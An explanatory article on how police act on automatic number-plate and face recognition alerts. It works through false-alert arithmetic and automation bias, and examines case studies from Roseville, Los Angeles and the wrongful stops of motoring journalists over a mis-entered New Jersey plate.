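# Police overreliance on number-plate and face recognition: how automated matches become stops and arrests

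## From a camera image to a police stop

Automatic number-plate recognition photographs passing vehicles, converts their number plates to text and compares the text with lists of vehicles that police are looking for. Face recognition software measures how closely a picture of a face resembles pictures that police already hold. In both cases a person, usually a police officer, receives the output and decides whether to pull a car over, question somebody or make an arrest. Overreliance means acting on that output without the checks that would have exposed a mistake.

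Plate reading is older than face recognition and used on a far larger scale. It began in Britain in the mid-1970s as an aid to terrorism investigations, according to *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center. The British call it ANPR and Americans call it ALPR, for automated license plate reader.

Flock Safety is the leading American supplier of plate readers. Seets counts more than 100,000 Flock cameras in the country, using a volunteer-maintained map. The company's own total is over 120,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*. On its sales page, *National LPR Network*, Flock advertises more than 20 billion plate reads a month and more than 4,800 connected police agencies. A read is one camera's record of one passing plate, so a commuter who drives past five cameras twice a day accounts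 for ten reads a day. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, that agencies in 49 states can search and share this data across jurisdictions. Other companies sell plate readers too, so the American total is higher than any of these figures.

Britain has one national system. *National ANPR Service* (2025), a police data protection assessment last updated in March 2026, lists 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras, which together send in over 100 million reads on an average day. The police keep each read for a year. They describe the network as possibly the largest vehicle surveillance system of its type in the world, though Flock's advertised volume works out at more than 650 million reads a day.

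Figures for face recognition are patchier. British police run over 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds pictures taken on arrest, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Thirteen forces had used live face recognition in public places by November 2025, but that count includes past users. PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* put the number of current users at seven or more in June 2026, with five others about to start. The Home Office is also paying for 40 more camera vans, which Statewatch estimates will bring the total to 50. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that the Home Office holds no data on how many people are scanned, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026). The United States seems to have no official national total of police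 face searches.

### How a plate leads to a stop

A camera on a pole or a patrol car photographs a vehicle. Software looks for the plate in the photograph, crops the image to it and reads the characters. In the United States, the software also has to work out which state issued the plate, because two states can issue the same characters. The result is a string of text with the time and place of the photograph.

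Dirt, glare or a tow bar can make a camera misread a plate, and some characters look alike. The Home Office's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) require a fixed camera to capture at least 98% of the plates that a human eye could see from the same position, and to read at least 95% of the captured plates correctly. Many cameras presumably do better, but a network that only just met the standard would get about five million of its 100 million daily reads wrong. Nearly all of those errors do no harm, since a misread matters only if it matches a plate that police want.

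The software then compares the string with a hot list, the list of wanted plates. American hot lists can include stolen cars and cars linked to child abductions. They can also include cars whose owners have unpaid parking tickets or appear in a gang database, according to the Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* (2020). Flock's network takes entries from the FBI, the national centre for missing children and at least 19 state databases. In Britain the entries come from the Police National Computer, the vehicle licensing agency, the motor insurers' record of uninsured vehicles and individual police users. The software checks only whether the string matches one on the list, not whether the reason for listing the car still holds or who is driving.

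If the strings match, an alert goes to a control room or to a screen in a patrol car. The British standards allow four seconds from read to alarm for a fixed camera and six for a mobile one. The car may well still be in sight by then, which is why the system is attractive and also why officers feel they have little time.

The officer should next check the alert, which takes about a minute. The alert normally comes with a photograph, and the officer can compare it with the computer's reading of the plate, look at the car, and ask a dispatcher whether the entry is still current. The British standards require police-owned systems to keep a cropped picture of every plate for this comparison. Flock Safety's user policy also tells users to confirm the computer's reading before they act on an alert. The officer then decides whether and how to stop the car. The options include an ordinary traffic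 stop and a high-risk stop, in which officers call for backup, usually draw their weapons and order people out of the car.

Many alerts never lead to a stop. According to criminologists writing in City Journal, a camera leads police to a stolen car only if the car passes a working camera, its plate is readable and already on the hot list, and an officer is free to respond. Most recovered stolen cars are found some other way.

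### How a face leads to a stop or an arrest

Face recognition software converts each picture into a template, a set of numbers that represents the features of the face. It then compares two templates to give a similarity score. The probability that the two pictures show the same person can be low even when the score is high, because it also depends on how many other people would have scored as high and on whether the person police are looking for is among the pictures at all.

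Police use the scores in two main ways. In live face recognition, officers draw up a watchlist of wanted people's pictures and set up a camera in a street or a station. The software compares each passing face with the watchlist and raises an alert only when a score exceeds a threshold, which the police can adjust. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, a higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but more missed ones. Most passers-by trigger no alert, and the system deletes their biometric data at once.

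Under the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), an officer or trained operator responds to an alert by looking at the camera image and the watchlist image side by side. They consider the lighting, the crowd and the system's performance, then decide whether to approach the person. The policy forbids acting on the alert alone. An officer who approaches the person can then ask for their name.

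The other use comes after a crime. An investigator takes a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, phone or video doorbell, and compares it with a database of photographs. The search typically returns a candidate list, which ranks people in the database by similarity to the probe. All forces in England and Wales run these searches, according to a Home Office guide also titled *Police use of facial recognition*. A trained operator looks through the results and, if one seems right, passes it to an investigating officer, who should weigh it with the other evidence.

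A search with a threshold can return no matches, but one that always returns the top ten or fifty faces will return them whether or not the culprit is in the database. If he isn't, the top match will be the innocent person in it who looks most like him. Police can add a threshold to these searches too, but a strong lookalike may pass it. A larger database is likely to contain a closer lookalike, which makes the human check harder because the operator is comparing faces that the software picked for their resemblance.

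Some forces also give officers a phone app that photographs a person during an encounter and searches a database for their face on the spot.

### What the law lets an officer do with a match

American courts have regularly held that police may check a number plate against a database without any suspicion. But to stop the car briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning the officer can state specific facts that suggest the person is breaking the law. For an arrest or a warrant, police need probable cause, which for an arrest means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect has committed a crime.

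A plate check can supply reasonable suspicion, the lower of these standards. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an officer could stop a truck after a check showed that its owner had a revoked licence, as long as nothing suggested that somebody else was driving. But the Brennan Center notes that the officer had run the plate by hand and confirmed that the truck matched the record. The ruling doesn't settle what an alert justifies when nobody has checked it.

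Neither standard requires certainty, so police can lawfully stop or arrest the wrong person. In Britain, too, an officer responding to a live facial recognition alert must form their own reasonable grounds before making an arrest.

### Where errors enter

The software can misread a plate or give two strangers' faces a high similarity score. These errors are more common among alerts than the software's overall accuracy would suggest. In a randomised trial in Vallejo, California, which the Brennan Center cites, 37% of hits from fixed plate readers and 35% of hits from readers on cars were misreads.

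The list can be wrong even when the software works perfectly. A database may still show a licence as suspended after it has become valid again, or list a car as stolen after its owner has recovered it. British agencies must review their lists at least every 28 days, and the national system deletes any list that has gone 56 days without a review. Under the standards, agencies should also remove entries that become inaccurate, but an outdated entry can remain for weeks before a scheduled review would find it. Face watchlists have a similar problem. In its guidance *Watchlist*, the College of Policing asks forces to take all reasonable steps to make sure that a picture shows the intended person and is the most up-to-date or suitable one they have.

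The human check can fail because nobody does it or because somebody does it badly. The action can be wrong even when every earlier step was right. For example, officers might draw their guns over an unpaid ticket, or assume that the person driving a stolen car stole it. The action also determines most of the harm, because a misread plate does not harm the driver if an officer looks at it and lets the car go.

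Two kinds of check guard against these errors, and police policies often don't distinguish them clearly. Verification means checking that the machine's output is right, by comparing the photographed plate with the text, calling the agency that listed the car, or looking again at the two faces. Corroboration means finding evidence, independent of the match, that points to the same person or vehicle, such as a phone record or a fingerprint. Verification can show that the car is the one on the list, but not who was driving it at a given time. The College of Policing's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* (2013) advises investigators that plate data covers the movements of a vehicle, not an individual, and that identifying a vehicle should not replace other enquiries.

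Corroboration matters even more for a face search. Two people can look so alike that even the most careful comparison of their photographs gives the wrong answer, and then only evidence other than the photographs can reveal the mistake.

### Why a tiny error rate can mean mostly false alerts

Police forces and vendors usually publish a false alert rate, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of plates or faces scanned. An officer who has just received an alert needs the false alert share, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of all alerts. The two can differ greatly for the same system on the same day.

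To see how they connect, let *h* be the share of passing vehicles or people that police really want, *a* the probability that the system correctly raises an alert for one of them, and *f* the probability that it raises a false alert for one that they don't want. Out of everything scanned, a fraction *ha* produces true alerts. The unwanted make up the remaining 1 − *h*, and they produce false alerts at the rate *f*, which gives a fraction (1 − *h*)*f*. That second fraction is the false alert rate. Dividing it by all alerts gives

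false alert share = (1 − *h*)*f* / ((1 − *h*)*f* + *ha*)

The share of alerts that are false can be high even when *f* is tiny, because *h* may be smaller still. Almost everybody who passes a camera is of no interest to the police, so even a very small chance of error can produce many false alerts, while few true alerts are possible. False alerts outnumber true ones whenever (1 − *h*)*f* is larger than *ha*, which can happen even with a perfect detection rate.

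The formula does not include the total number of scans. If twice as much traffic passes a camera, with the same mix of vehicles, the number of false alerts doubles but the share stays the same. The share does depend on *h*, so the same software with the same settings will look better at a spot that wanted people frequent than on an ordinary high street.

The published false alert rates for live face recognition measure errors in comparing faces and leave out errors in the watchlist. Under the College of Policing's definitions, an alert is true when the person in the street is the person in the watchlist picture, so an alert for somebody who should have been removed from the list last month would still count as true.

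### Automation bias

Nearly every policy on these systems relies on a human to catch the errors. Research on how well people do this began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied how pilots use automated cockpit aids, coined the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction despite visible evidence against it. An officer who stops a car on a misread plate, with the real plate a few metres ahead, makes an error of commission.

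In a 1993 flight-simulation study, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people supervising an automated system caught fewer of its failures when it performed consistently than when its performance varied. Police work differs from a flight simulation, and researchers have since run experiments on people who check face matches. But if the finding applies to police work, an officer may be quicker to catch a mistake from a plate reader that is often wrong than from one that has been right all month.

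## Roseville, California: most alerts misread, no wrongful stops reported

Roseville, a suburb of Sacramento, switched to Flock's cameras in 2021. CBS News' *Roseville Police Turn To Special Traffic Cameras* reported that the city had ten of them at traffic lights and approval for ten more. In 2023 and 2024 the cameras sent police 1,427 alerts, about two a day, for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. The Roseville Police Department later analysed these alerts and reports on its website that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct matches. It also reports that no misread led to a stop or an arrest.

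The analysis became national news in July 2026, when Business Insider reported on hundreds of pages of the department's records. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* quotes that article at length. Some of the coverage misreported the results. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* said in its headline that the cameras read plates correctly 29% of the time, but 29% is the share of alerts that were correct. The analysis doesn't cover the many plates that the cameras read without triggering an alert.

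### How a camera misreads a plate

Many misreads come from characters that look alike. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over plate readers, says in *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) that the readers commonly confuse 0 with O and 2 with 7. Roseville's records include a 9 read as an 8, a 3 as a 2 and a 1 as a 4, according to *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by the public relations firm Red Banyan. Swapping one digit for another is especially troublesome because the result still looks like a valid plate and may well belong to another car, whereas a read that no state could have issued will match nothing.

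Dirt or a plate holder can hide part of a character. A sheriff's office in South Carolina blamed one misread on a tinted plate cover. Blurry photographs and trees in front of the plate also make misreads more likely, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). In Roseville, the software also seems to have output guesses for plates the camera had only partly captured, when it could have discarded those reads.

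Some of these causes stay with the car, so the error repeats. Flock's cameras misread the 9 on one Roseville driver's plate as an 8 at least six times, and a police supervisor joked about having memorised the plate. Because of such repeats, the 1,011 misread alerts must involve fewer than 1,011 drivers. If the stolen car whose plate does have the 8 drove past, its alert would show the same text, and a dispatcher who dismissed it from memory would miss a real match.

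State plate designs also cause false matches. Some New Jersey plates have two small characters between the large ones. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, were looking for the plate 34 03 DTM when they detained a motoring writer whose test car had the plate 34 10 DTM. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026), the writer explains that whoever entered the stolen plate had left out the small characters. Flock's software didn't read them on the test car either, so the two plates matched as 34 DTM.

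Flock's readers also misidentified the state in about one read in ten when the security research firm IPVM tested them in 2021, according to reporting that Techdirt quotes. Even a correct read can match the wrong vehicle where a state issues the same characters twice, as Rhode Island and Massachusetts do across plate types such as passenger cars and trailers. Red Banyan argues that duplicate plate numbers can't explain the errors in Roseville, because California uses different formats for different classes of vehicle and the department's records describe misread characters.

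### How an accurate camera can send mostly false alerts

Flock has at various times claimed that its system is between 93% and 99% accurate, according to Jalopnik. Those figures concern everything that passes the camera, whereas Roseville's 71% is the share of alerts that were false, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

Flock's own figures also measure different things. The company says its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates, and that they read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. A Californian car's plate usually has seven characters, so if errors were independent, 96% accuracy per character would mean that the cameras read only about 75% of plates entirely correctly (0.96 to the seventh power). Errors probably aren't independent, since one blurred photograph can spoil several characters at once, and "more than 96%" allows for a higher figure. Flock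 hasn't published the method behind these numbers, so there is no way to tell how they relate.

At the lowest claimed accuracy, 93% of plates, the cameras would misread about 70,000 of every million plates. If ten of the million belonged to cars that police want, the cameras would raise about nine true alerts. The ten is an assumption, because the department's statement doesn't say how many plates its cameras read. Roseville had 2.4 false alerts for every true one, so about 23 false alerts would accompany those nine. Only about one misread in 3,100 would have to match a plate on the hot list to produce that many.

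In terms of the false-alert formula, *h* is 10 in a million, *a* is 0.93 and *f* is about 23 in a million. The false alert rate is about 0.002% and the false alert share is 71%, from the same cameras over the same period. Other assumptions give the same share:

| Wanted cars per million reads | Plates read correctly | True alerts | Misreads | False alerts at Roseville's ratio | Misreads that must match a listed plate |
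|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 9 | 70,000 | 23 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 10 | 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 24 | 1 in 420 |
| 100 | 93% | 93 | 70,000 | 226 | 1 in 310 |

So Flock's claims could be true even though most of Roseville's alerts were wrong. But the calculation doesn't confirm the claims, because 71% of alerts could also be false with a camera that read only 75% of plates correctly.

A longer hot list can also produce more false alerts. A national list includes many cars that will never come near Roseville. These cars add almost no true alerts, but a misread could match any of their plates. Checking which state issued the plate should rule out many of these accidental matches, provided the software identifies the state correctly.

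Flock says on its website that police flag only nine of every million alerts as inaccurate, a claim that Security Management's *Clocking Flock* could not verify. At that rate, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce the 1,011 errors that Roseville found in 1,427 alerts. The likeliest explanation is that officers usually ignore bad alerts rather than report them to Flock, in which case the figure is a poor measure of accuracy.

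### Flock's reply and the cars it missed

Flock told Business Insider that Roseville had asked for a "particularly unique deployment". The cameras photograph only the backs of vehicles, use older hardware, and are higher and farther from the traffic than the company usually recommends. The city says it chose rear views to avoid photographing people's faces. Flock also says the cameras' performance has since improved significantly, which the police department disputes.

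Some evidence supports the department. In April 2025, after the two years covered by the analysis, a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. That week may have been unusually bad, but supervisors had been complaining for some time about what they called "blatant misreads", according to Carscoops, and a Flock product manager wrote back about working on new code to detect missed cars automatically.

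Flock's explanation is plausible, because a plate takes up less of the picture when the camera is farther away, and a steep angle distorts the characters. But police lease the cameras from Flock, and Jalopnik reasonably asks why the company didn't replace or move the old ones. Jon Polly, a security consultant interviewed by Security Management, suspects a more general problem. He says Flock uses fairly ordinary surveillance cameras, which depend heavily on light and weather and struggle with fast traffic, while specialised plate readers can read plates on cars travelling at up to 200 miles an hour.

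An independent test could show how much of the problem is specific to Roseville. Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* advises buyers to test cameras at night, in bad weather, in glare and at different speeds. But IPVM says that Flock blocked it from buying cameras for further tests after 2021. IPVM also quotes the American Civil Liberties Union naming Flock as an example of a company that refuses independent review.

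The cameras also failed at least twice to get a usable picture of a suspect's plate as the vehicle passed through Roseville's network. Misses like these don't appear among the 1,427 alerts, so the 71% figure doesn't measure how common they are. To measure that, the department would have to check what share of the wanted cars known to have passed a camera triggered an alert. If Flock discarded every doubtful read, Roseville would get fewer false alerts but probably miss more wanted cars.

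Roseville has kept the system, and the department credits it with helping in cases ranging from petty theft to attempted homicide. In one case, officers confirmed an alert for a felony vehicle, then found the vehicle's user outside a shop that the user had just stolen from.

### Earlier figures from Vallejo and Menlo Park

Vallejo, also in California, had already found that many of its alerts were misreads. The best-designed study, a randomised trial there, produced the misread shares of 35% and 37% mentioned earlier. According to PoliceOne's *Policing Matters Podcast*, Vallejo police were considering whether to buy plate readers and didn't want to rely on the vendor's word, so they set up the trial with researchers from New York University. Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* published the results in 2018.

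According to Mark43's *Why our Police Department Conducted Data-Driven and Experimental Trials*, all the patrol cars in the trial had plate readers, but a random draw decided which cars showed alerts to their officers. In the other cars, the readers silently recorded hits for the researchers to retrieve later. Cars with working alerts detected 140% more stolen vehicles. So plate readers can be useful even when more than a third of their hits are misreads, and a department that only counted recovered cars would never learn about the misreads. The readers also produced many hits for lost or stolen plates, often duplicates, which the police thought might have dulled officers' response to the real ones.

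Menlo Park's figures come from routine reports with no comparison group. A city ordinance passed in May 2014 required regular reports on plate readers, and the first covered July to October of that year. Three readers, two on patrol cars and one on an unmarked vehicle, captured 263,430 plates and produced 141 hits. The "vast majority" of these were false reads, according to the report as quoted in Privacy SOS's *Police captured a quarter million license plate records*, but it gives no exact share. In TheBlaze's *License Plate Readers in This City Track 263,430 Cars* (2014), a police spokeswoman defined a false read as one where the computer's text differs from the photographed plate, such as an 8 read as a B. The readers led to one recovered car and one arrest. Even if all 141 hits had been false, they would have made up only 0.05% of the plates captured.

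These shares can't reliably rank the three cities' cameras. Vallejo's hits included lost and stolen plates, while Roseville counted only alerts for stolen and felony vehicles, so the share of wanted cars in the traffic probably differed too.

### What Roseville checks before a stop

Each of Roseville's 1,011 misreads could have led an officer to pursue the wrong car. The department says its checks prevented this and lists them in order.

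A dispatcher first compares the photograph of the plate with the entry on the hot list. This should catch most misreads, since a person can usually read the plate correctly from the photograph. It takes perhaps a few seconds and doesn't require sending an officer. The check is less reliable when the photograph is blurred or shows only part of the plate, which is also when the software is most likely to make a mistake.

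Next the dispatcher contacts the agency that listed the car to confirm that police still want it. This is the main protection against outdated entries, which can't be detected by looking at the plate. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told The Drive (*Flock's CEO Wants Zero Wrongful Stops. I Wasn't the First*) that the FBI's national list is in effect a static file with no way to send corrections back. The call makes up for some of that, but it takes more time and work than looking at a picture because somebody at the other agency has to answer and look up the record. During the wait, a car going 30 miles an hour gets half a mile farther away every minute.

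If the plate still appears to match, officers search the area where the camera photographed the car. An officer who finds it must check that the physical plate matches the one on the list. This catches misreads that the dispatcher missed because the photograph was bad, and cases where officers have found a similar car nearby. Getting close enough to read the plate takes time, though, and may alert a driver who really is a suspect.

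The officer then reads the plate number to dispatch over the radio, which takes a few seconds. Officers can misread plates too, or see the number they expect, and the read-back gives a second person a chance to notice. The officer may stop the vehicle only after the department confirms that it is still linked to an active criminal violation.

The order of the steps is sensible because the easiest check comes first and removes most of the bad alerts before officers spend time looking for a car. The department also says that an alert alone never justifies a stop and that officers need independent grounds, but the listed steps only verify the alert and require no evidence beyond the plate and a current list entry. The checks might also have failed in the New Jersey case, where the listing was incomplete, unless somebody had asked why the real plate had two extra characters.

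Roseville's two alerts a day also leave a dispatcher plenty of time for a phone call. Oakland's Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, about 3,000 a day, according to a police report described in Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. Officers there left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off. Roseville's sequence could hardly work at that volume without far more staff or a much shorter hot list.

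### How far to trust the zero

The claim that no misread led to a stop comes from the department, and no outside audit of it seems to have been published. The department's internal affairs unit, called the Professional Standards Unit, audits the system every 60 days, but its audits cover user accounts, searches and manual hot-list entries. To check the claim, an auditor would have to compare the times of the 1,011 misreads with dispatch logs and body-camera footage.

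For Roseville to have had no wrongful stops, the checks must have caught almost every misread, since even a 99% success rate would have let about ten through. The claim could still be true, because several people would have had to miss the same wrong character before a misread led to a stop. The Institute for Justice, which compiles wrongful stops from news reports and court records, lists Roseville for its misread alerts but describes no wrongful stop there. This is only weak evidence, because the group considers its list an undercount, and a driver who got an apology after two minutes may never have told a reporter or a lawyer.

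A petition, *Remove Flock Safety License Plate Cameras from Roseville, CA*, asks for full publication of the internal review and for regular public accuracy reports. CBS News' *Roseville residents raise privacy concerns over Flock license plate reader cameras* (2026) reports that a group called Deflock Roseville held a public forum about the cameras in October 2026. The Institute for Justice found only one place with regular reporting of this kind, Oak Park, Illinois, where an oversight board published the results. In a typical period there, officers released the drivers in a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert because of problems with the data.

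Roseville's count of zero wrongful stops also covers only misreads. The other 416 alerts were correct matches, which seems to mean that the cameras read the plates properly and the plates were on the list. The department doesn't say how many of those cars were already back with their owners, or whether officers stopped any of them.

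## Los Angeles: plates read correctly, records out of date or incomplete

Los Angeles, unlike Roseville, has at least a partial count of alerts for cars that police should no longer have been looking for. The count comes from *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Office of the Inspector General of the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). The review covers August and September 2025, when officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct reads of a listed plate, but investigation then showed that the cars weren't stolen. Better cameras wouldn't have prevented these alerts, because the software had read the plates correctly.

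### From 210 million reads to 74 arrests

About 1,500 LAPD patrol cars have a plate reader built into their Axon video system. About 140 of those cars also have a Motorola Solutions reader on the roof. The department also gets data from 298 readers on poles, 160 from Motorola and 138 from Flock, and has seven readers on trailers. Only Axon's software lets officers record how they responded to an alert, so the inspector general could trace outcomes only for alerts from the Axon readers.

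| Stage | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Plate reads | 210,568,103 | The department's plate readers of all types |
| Alerts | about 50,180 | In-car cameras only, repeats included |
| Distinct plates | 5,911 | The plates behind those alerts |
| "No action taken" | 4,575 | Includes alerts for which the officer entered nothing |
| Inaccurate entries | 1,182 | Plate confirmed, but the recorded action didn't fit what happened |
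| Stolen cars recovered | 337 | |
| Cars found not to be stolen | 161 | Plate read correctly |
| Stolen plates recovered | 24 | Plates on cars that nobody had reported stolen |
| Stops that ended in arrest | 68 | 74 arrests; 46 of the stops were high-risk |
| Pursuits | 9 | Their arrests are among the 74 |

The alerts come to about 820 a day, or roughly one per patrol car every two days if all the cars were out. The average listed plate set off between eight and nine alerts. Much of this is repetition, because when several patrol cars converge on a vehicle, each car's camera reads the plate again. The reads include those from pole and roof cameras but the alerts don't, so the ratio of one alert to 4,200 reads doesn't show how often a read produces an alert.

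The lower rows of the table don't add up either. Even without recovered cars, 4,575, 1,182 and 161 total 5,918, seven more than the number of distinct plates. Some rows must overlap, or count alerts where others count plates. The inspector general warns that the data is not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

The system does find stolen cars. Most of the 337 recoveries seem to have involved no arrest, presumably because many of the cars were parked and empty. Of the people arrested, 34 faced charges of taking a vehicle without the owner's consent and 15 of grand theft auto. All nine pursuits ended with a suspect in custody. In one, officers used force to handcuff the suspect, and in another, the fleeing car damaged its underside on the road. An LAPD commander, Randy Goddard, called plate readers "a proven public safety tool", according to MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission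 OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026).

### Where the 32.3% error rate comes from

Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gave the system an error rate of 32.3%. Officers recovered 337 stolen cars and found that 161 others were not stolen, and 161 / (161 + 337) is 32.3%.

The figure is the share of false alerts among those where somebody found out whether the car was stolen and recorded one of these two results. The cameras read all 161 plates correctly, so it isn't their error rate. The alerts came from Axon's cameras, not Flock's as the article says.

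Dividing the same 161 by all 5,911 plates gives 2.7%, and dividing it by all the alerts gives 0.3%. Both figures are too low because they count every car that nobody investigated as a correct alert. For 4,575 plates, officers either chose "no action taken" or chose nothing and the software filled it in. An officer who looked up the plate, learned that the owner had the car back and drove on without touching the screen would leave the same record as an officer who was busy with another call. The true number of outdated entries could therefore be well above 161.

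Officers' entries also contradict each other. The software accepts only one outcome per alert from each officer, and several officers at the same scene may choose different outcomes. The inspector general couldn't reliably tell which officer had led a stop, so it is hard to work out what happened to any particular driver.

404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that police pulled over all 161 drivers, but the inspector general doesn't say how many were stopped. "Subsequent investigation" could mean a stop, a radio call or a look at a parked car. Some of the drivers were probably stopped, and the review warns of wrongful detentions and of confrontations with serious consequences.

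It's also unknown how many innocent drivers faced drawn guns. The 46 high-risk stops in the table all ended in arrest, because the inspector general checked body-camera recordings only for the 68 stops that did. The count therefore leaves out drivers whom officers ordered out of a car at gunpoint and then released, as well as drivers stopped over a misread. The review gives no total for misreads, so nobody can compare Los Angeles with Roseville's 71%.

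### How a recovered car stays on the list

LAPD patrol cars compare plates with entries in three databases. The California Department of Justice runs a statewide one, where a car stays listed until somebody finds it and the agency that listed it removes the entry. A civilian LAPD unit works around the clock adding and removing the department's entries for stolen cars, but it can't change another agency's entries. The LAPD keeps the second database, where manual entries expire after three days. The third belongs to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, and its entries don't expire automatically.

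Automatic expiry would remove some outdated entries, but also entries for cars that are still missing. Three days may be long enough for a lookout for a suspect on the move, but a stolen car can easily be missing for longer.

Officers can't tell from looking at the car that an entry is outdated. The make and colour will match the record because it is the car that somebody reported stolen.

A call to the agency that listed the car works better, but only if that agency knows the car has been found. If the owner finds the car, drives it home and forgets to tell the police, the agency will confirm in good faith that it is stolen. Only the owner or the driver can then correct the record, and the police might not speak to either of them until after the stop.

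Outdated entries also cause more alerts than their number on the list would suggest. People who have their cars back drive them to work every day. A thief may hide a stolen car, strip it or put another car's plates on it. Let *s* be the share of list entries that are out of date, and let *k* be how many times likelier one of those cars is to set off an alert than a car that is still missing. If the cameras never misread a plate, then

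false alert share = *sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

If 5% of entries are out of date and each triggers as many alerts as a current entry (*k* = 1), 5% of alerts are false. If each triggers 10 times as many (*k* = 10), 34% are false. Both inputs are invented, since nobody seems to have measured either for Los Angeles. With these values, a list can be 95% correct and still produce about the proportion of false alerts that the press reported.

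In Oak Park, Illinois, a third or more of alert-based stops ended in release over data problems. That is similar to the Los Angeles figure, but the two measure different things, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The Oak Park figure is more useful because it is a share of stops, which is what the coverage of Los Angeles claimed to report.

The record can also affect how officers carry out the stop. An LAPD alert doesn't immediately show why a plate is on the list, so officers must look up the reason on the patrol car's computer and use it to decide whether to make a high-risk stop. If the entry is out of date, the lookup repeats the error and may make the stop more dangerous. In 2018, sheriff's deputies in California held Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, at gunpoint over a rental car that was still listed as stolen after its recovery.

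Under LAPD policy, officers "shall attempt to verify" a record before an investigative stop. Because the policy requires only an attempt, officers can stop a car that is about to turn off the road before they have verified the record, but they can also go ahead after trying once and getting no answer.

### One lost plate, stops in two states

An entry can also be wrong from the start, as it was for the motoring writer whom police detained in Plymouth, Minnesota. In 2026 a California production studio lost a New Jersey manufacturer plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot and reported the loss to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. Jaguar Land Rover used the plate on its press cars. According to Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops*, the plate was entered into the system as 34 DTM, and as stolen instead of lost.

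Without the two small digits in the middle, the entry could match any of 100 plates, from 34 00 DTM to 34 99 DTM. The company had several of these plates on cars it lends to journalists.

Joel Feder, an editor at The Drive, was in Plymouth testing a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM. Police tracked the car for days through Flock alerts. A Plymouth officer wrote in the police report that an alert for a stolen plate, New Jersey 34DTM, arrived shortly before noon on 28 June (Ganshyn, 2026). The officer looked up the plate in the FBI's national database and found that it was a lost manufacturer plate.

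This check, apparently made before the stop, gave the officer a reason for doubt. A lost plate is weaker evidence than a stolen plate that a car has been stolen, and a manufacturer may have dozens of similar plates. The plate on the Range Rover also had two more characters than the plate in the alert. Four police cars still surrounded Feder and his wife in a shop's car park, and it took about an hour to sort out the mistake.

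According to Feder (2026), Ganshyn said police were tracking four other cars with 34 ## DTM plates around Minnesota that week. The Plymouth officers now knew the entry was wrong but couldn't correct it. Ganshyn told Feder to drive straight home and leave the Range Rover there. Kalmowitz (2026) reported in *A Flock Camera Error Ended With An Auto Journalist Detained By Police* that Plymouth police also told the couple that officers in neighbouring Minneapolis "definitely would've come at you with guns drawn".

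The correction had to come from California, and at first there was confusion about which agency should make it. Feder originally named the LAPD, but the sheriff's department had taken the report.

More than two weeks after the alert in Plymouth, the wrong entry led to a police stop in Nebraska. Esterdahl (2026) described the stop, in a Range Rover Sport from the same fleet, in *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop*. By then, Jaguar Land Rover had told motoring journalists that only one plate was missing. A replacement for Esterdahl's plate had reached the regional fleet office the day before the stop, but nobody had put it on the car.

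The Nebraska officer soon concluded that the car probably wasn't stolen and tried to confirm this with its vehicle identification number. This check would normally settle the matter, but the police database had no record of the number because manufacturers' press cars have never been sold or registered in the usual way. Although Esterdahl showed the officer insurance and ownership papers, the stop lasted 90 minutes in 98-degree heat (37°C). The manufacturer can move its plates from car to car, so even a complete entry for 34 03 DTM wouldn't have identified a particular vehicle.

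Esterdahl thinks the officer did everything right and blames the entry. Flock's chief communications officer made a similar defence, telling Feder that the system had worked "correctly", according to Jalopnik. Ganshyn also told Feder that the problem was the original report, which would keep setting off alerts wherever police used Flock until somebody corrected it.

The error did begin with a person typing in a plate, but Flock's defence leaves out the software's part in it. 3410DTM and 34DTM are different, so a camera that read the whole plate and required an exact match would have raised no alert. Feder says the cameras read only the large characters, while Esterdahl describes a system that flagged any plate with the same beginning and end. It isn't clear which description is correct, but in both cases the software treated different plates as the same one.

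If Feder's explanation is correct, changing the entry to 3403DTM would stop the false alerts, but the cameras would still read 34DTM, so a car with the missing plate could drive past without a match.

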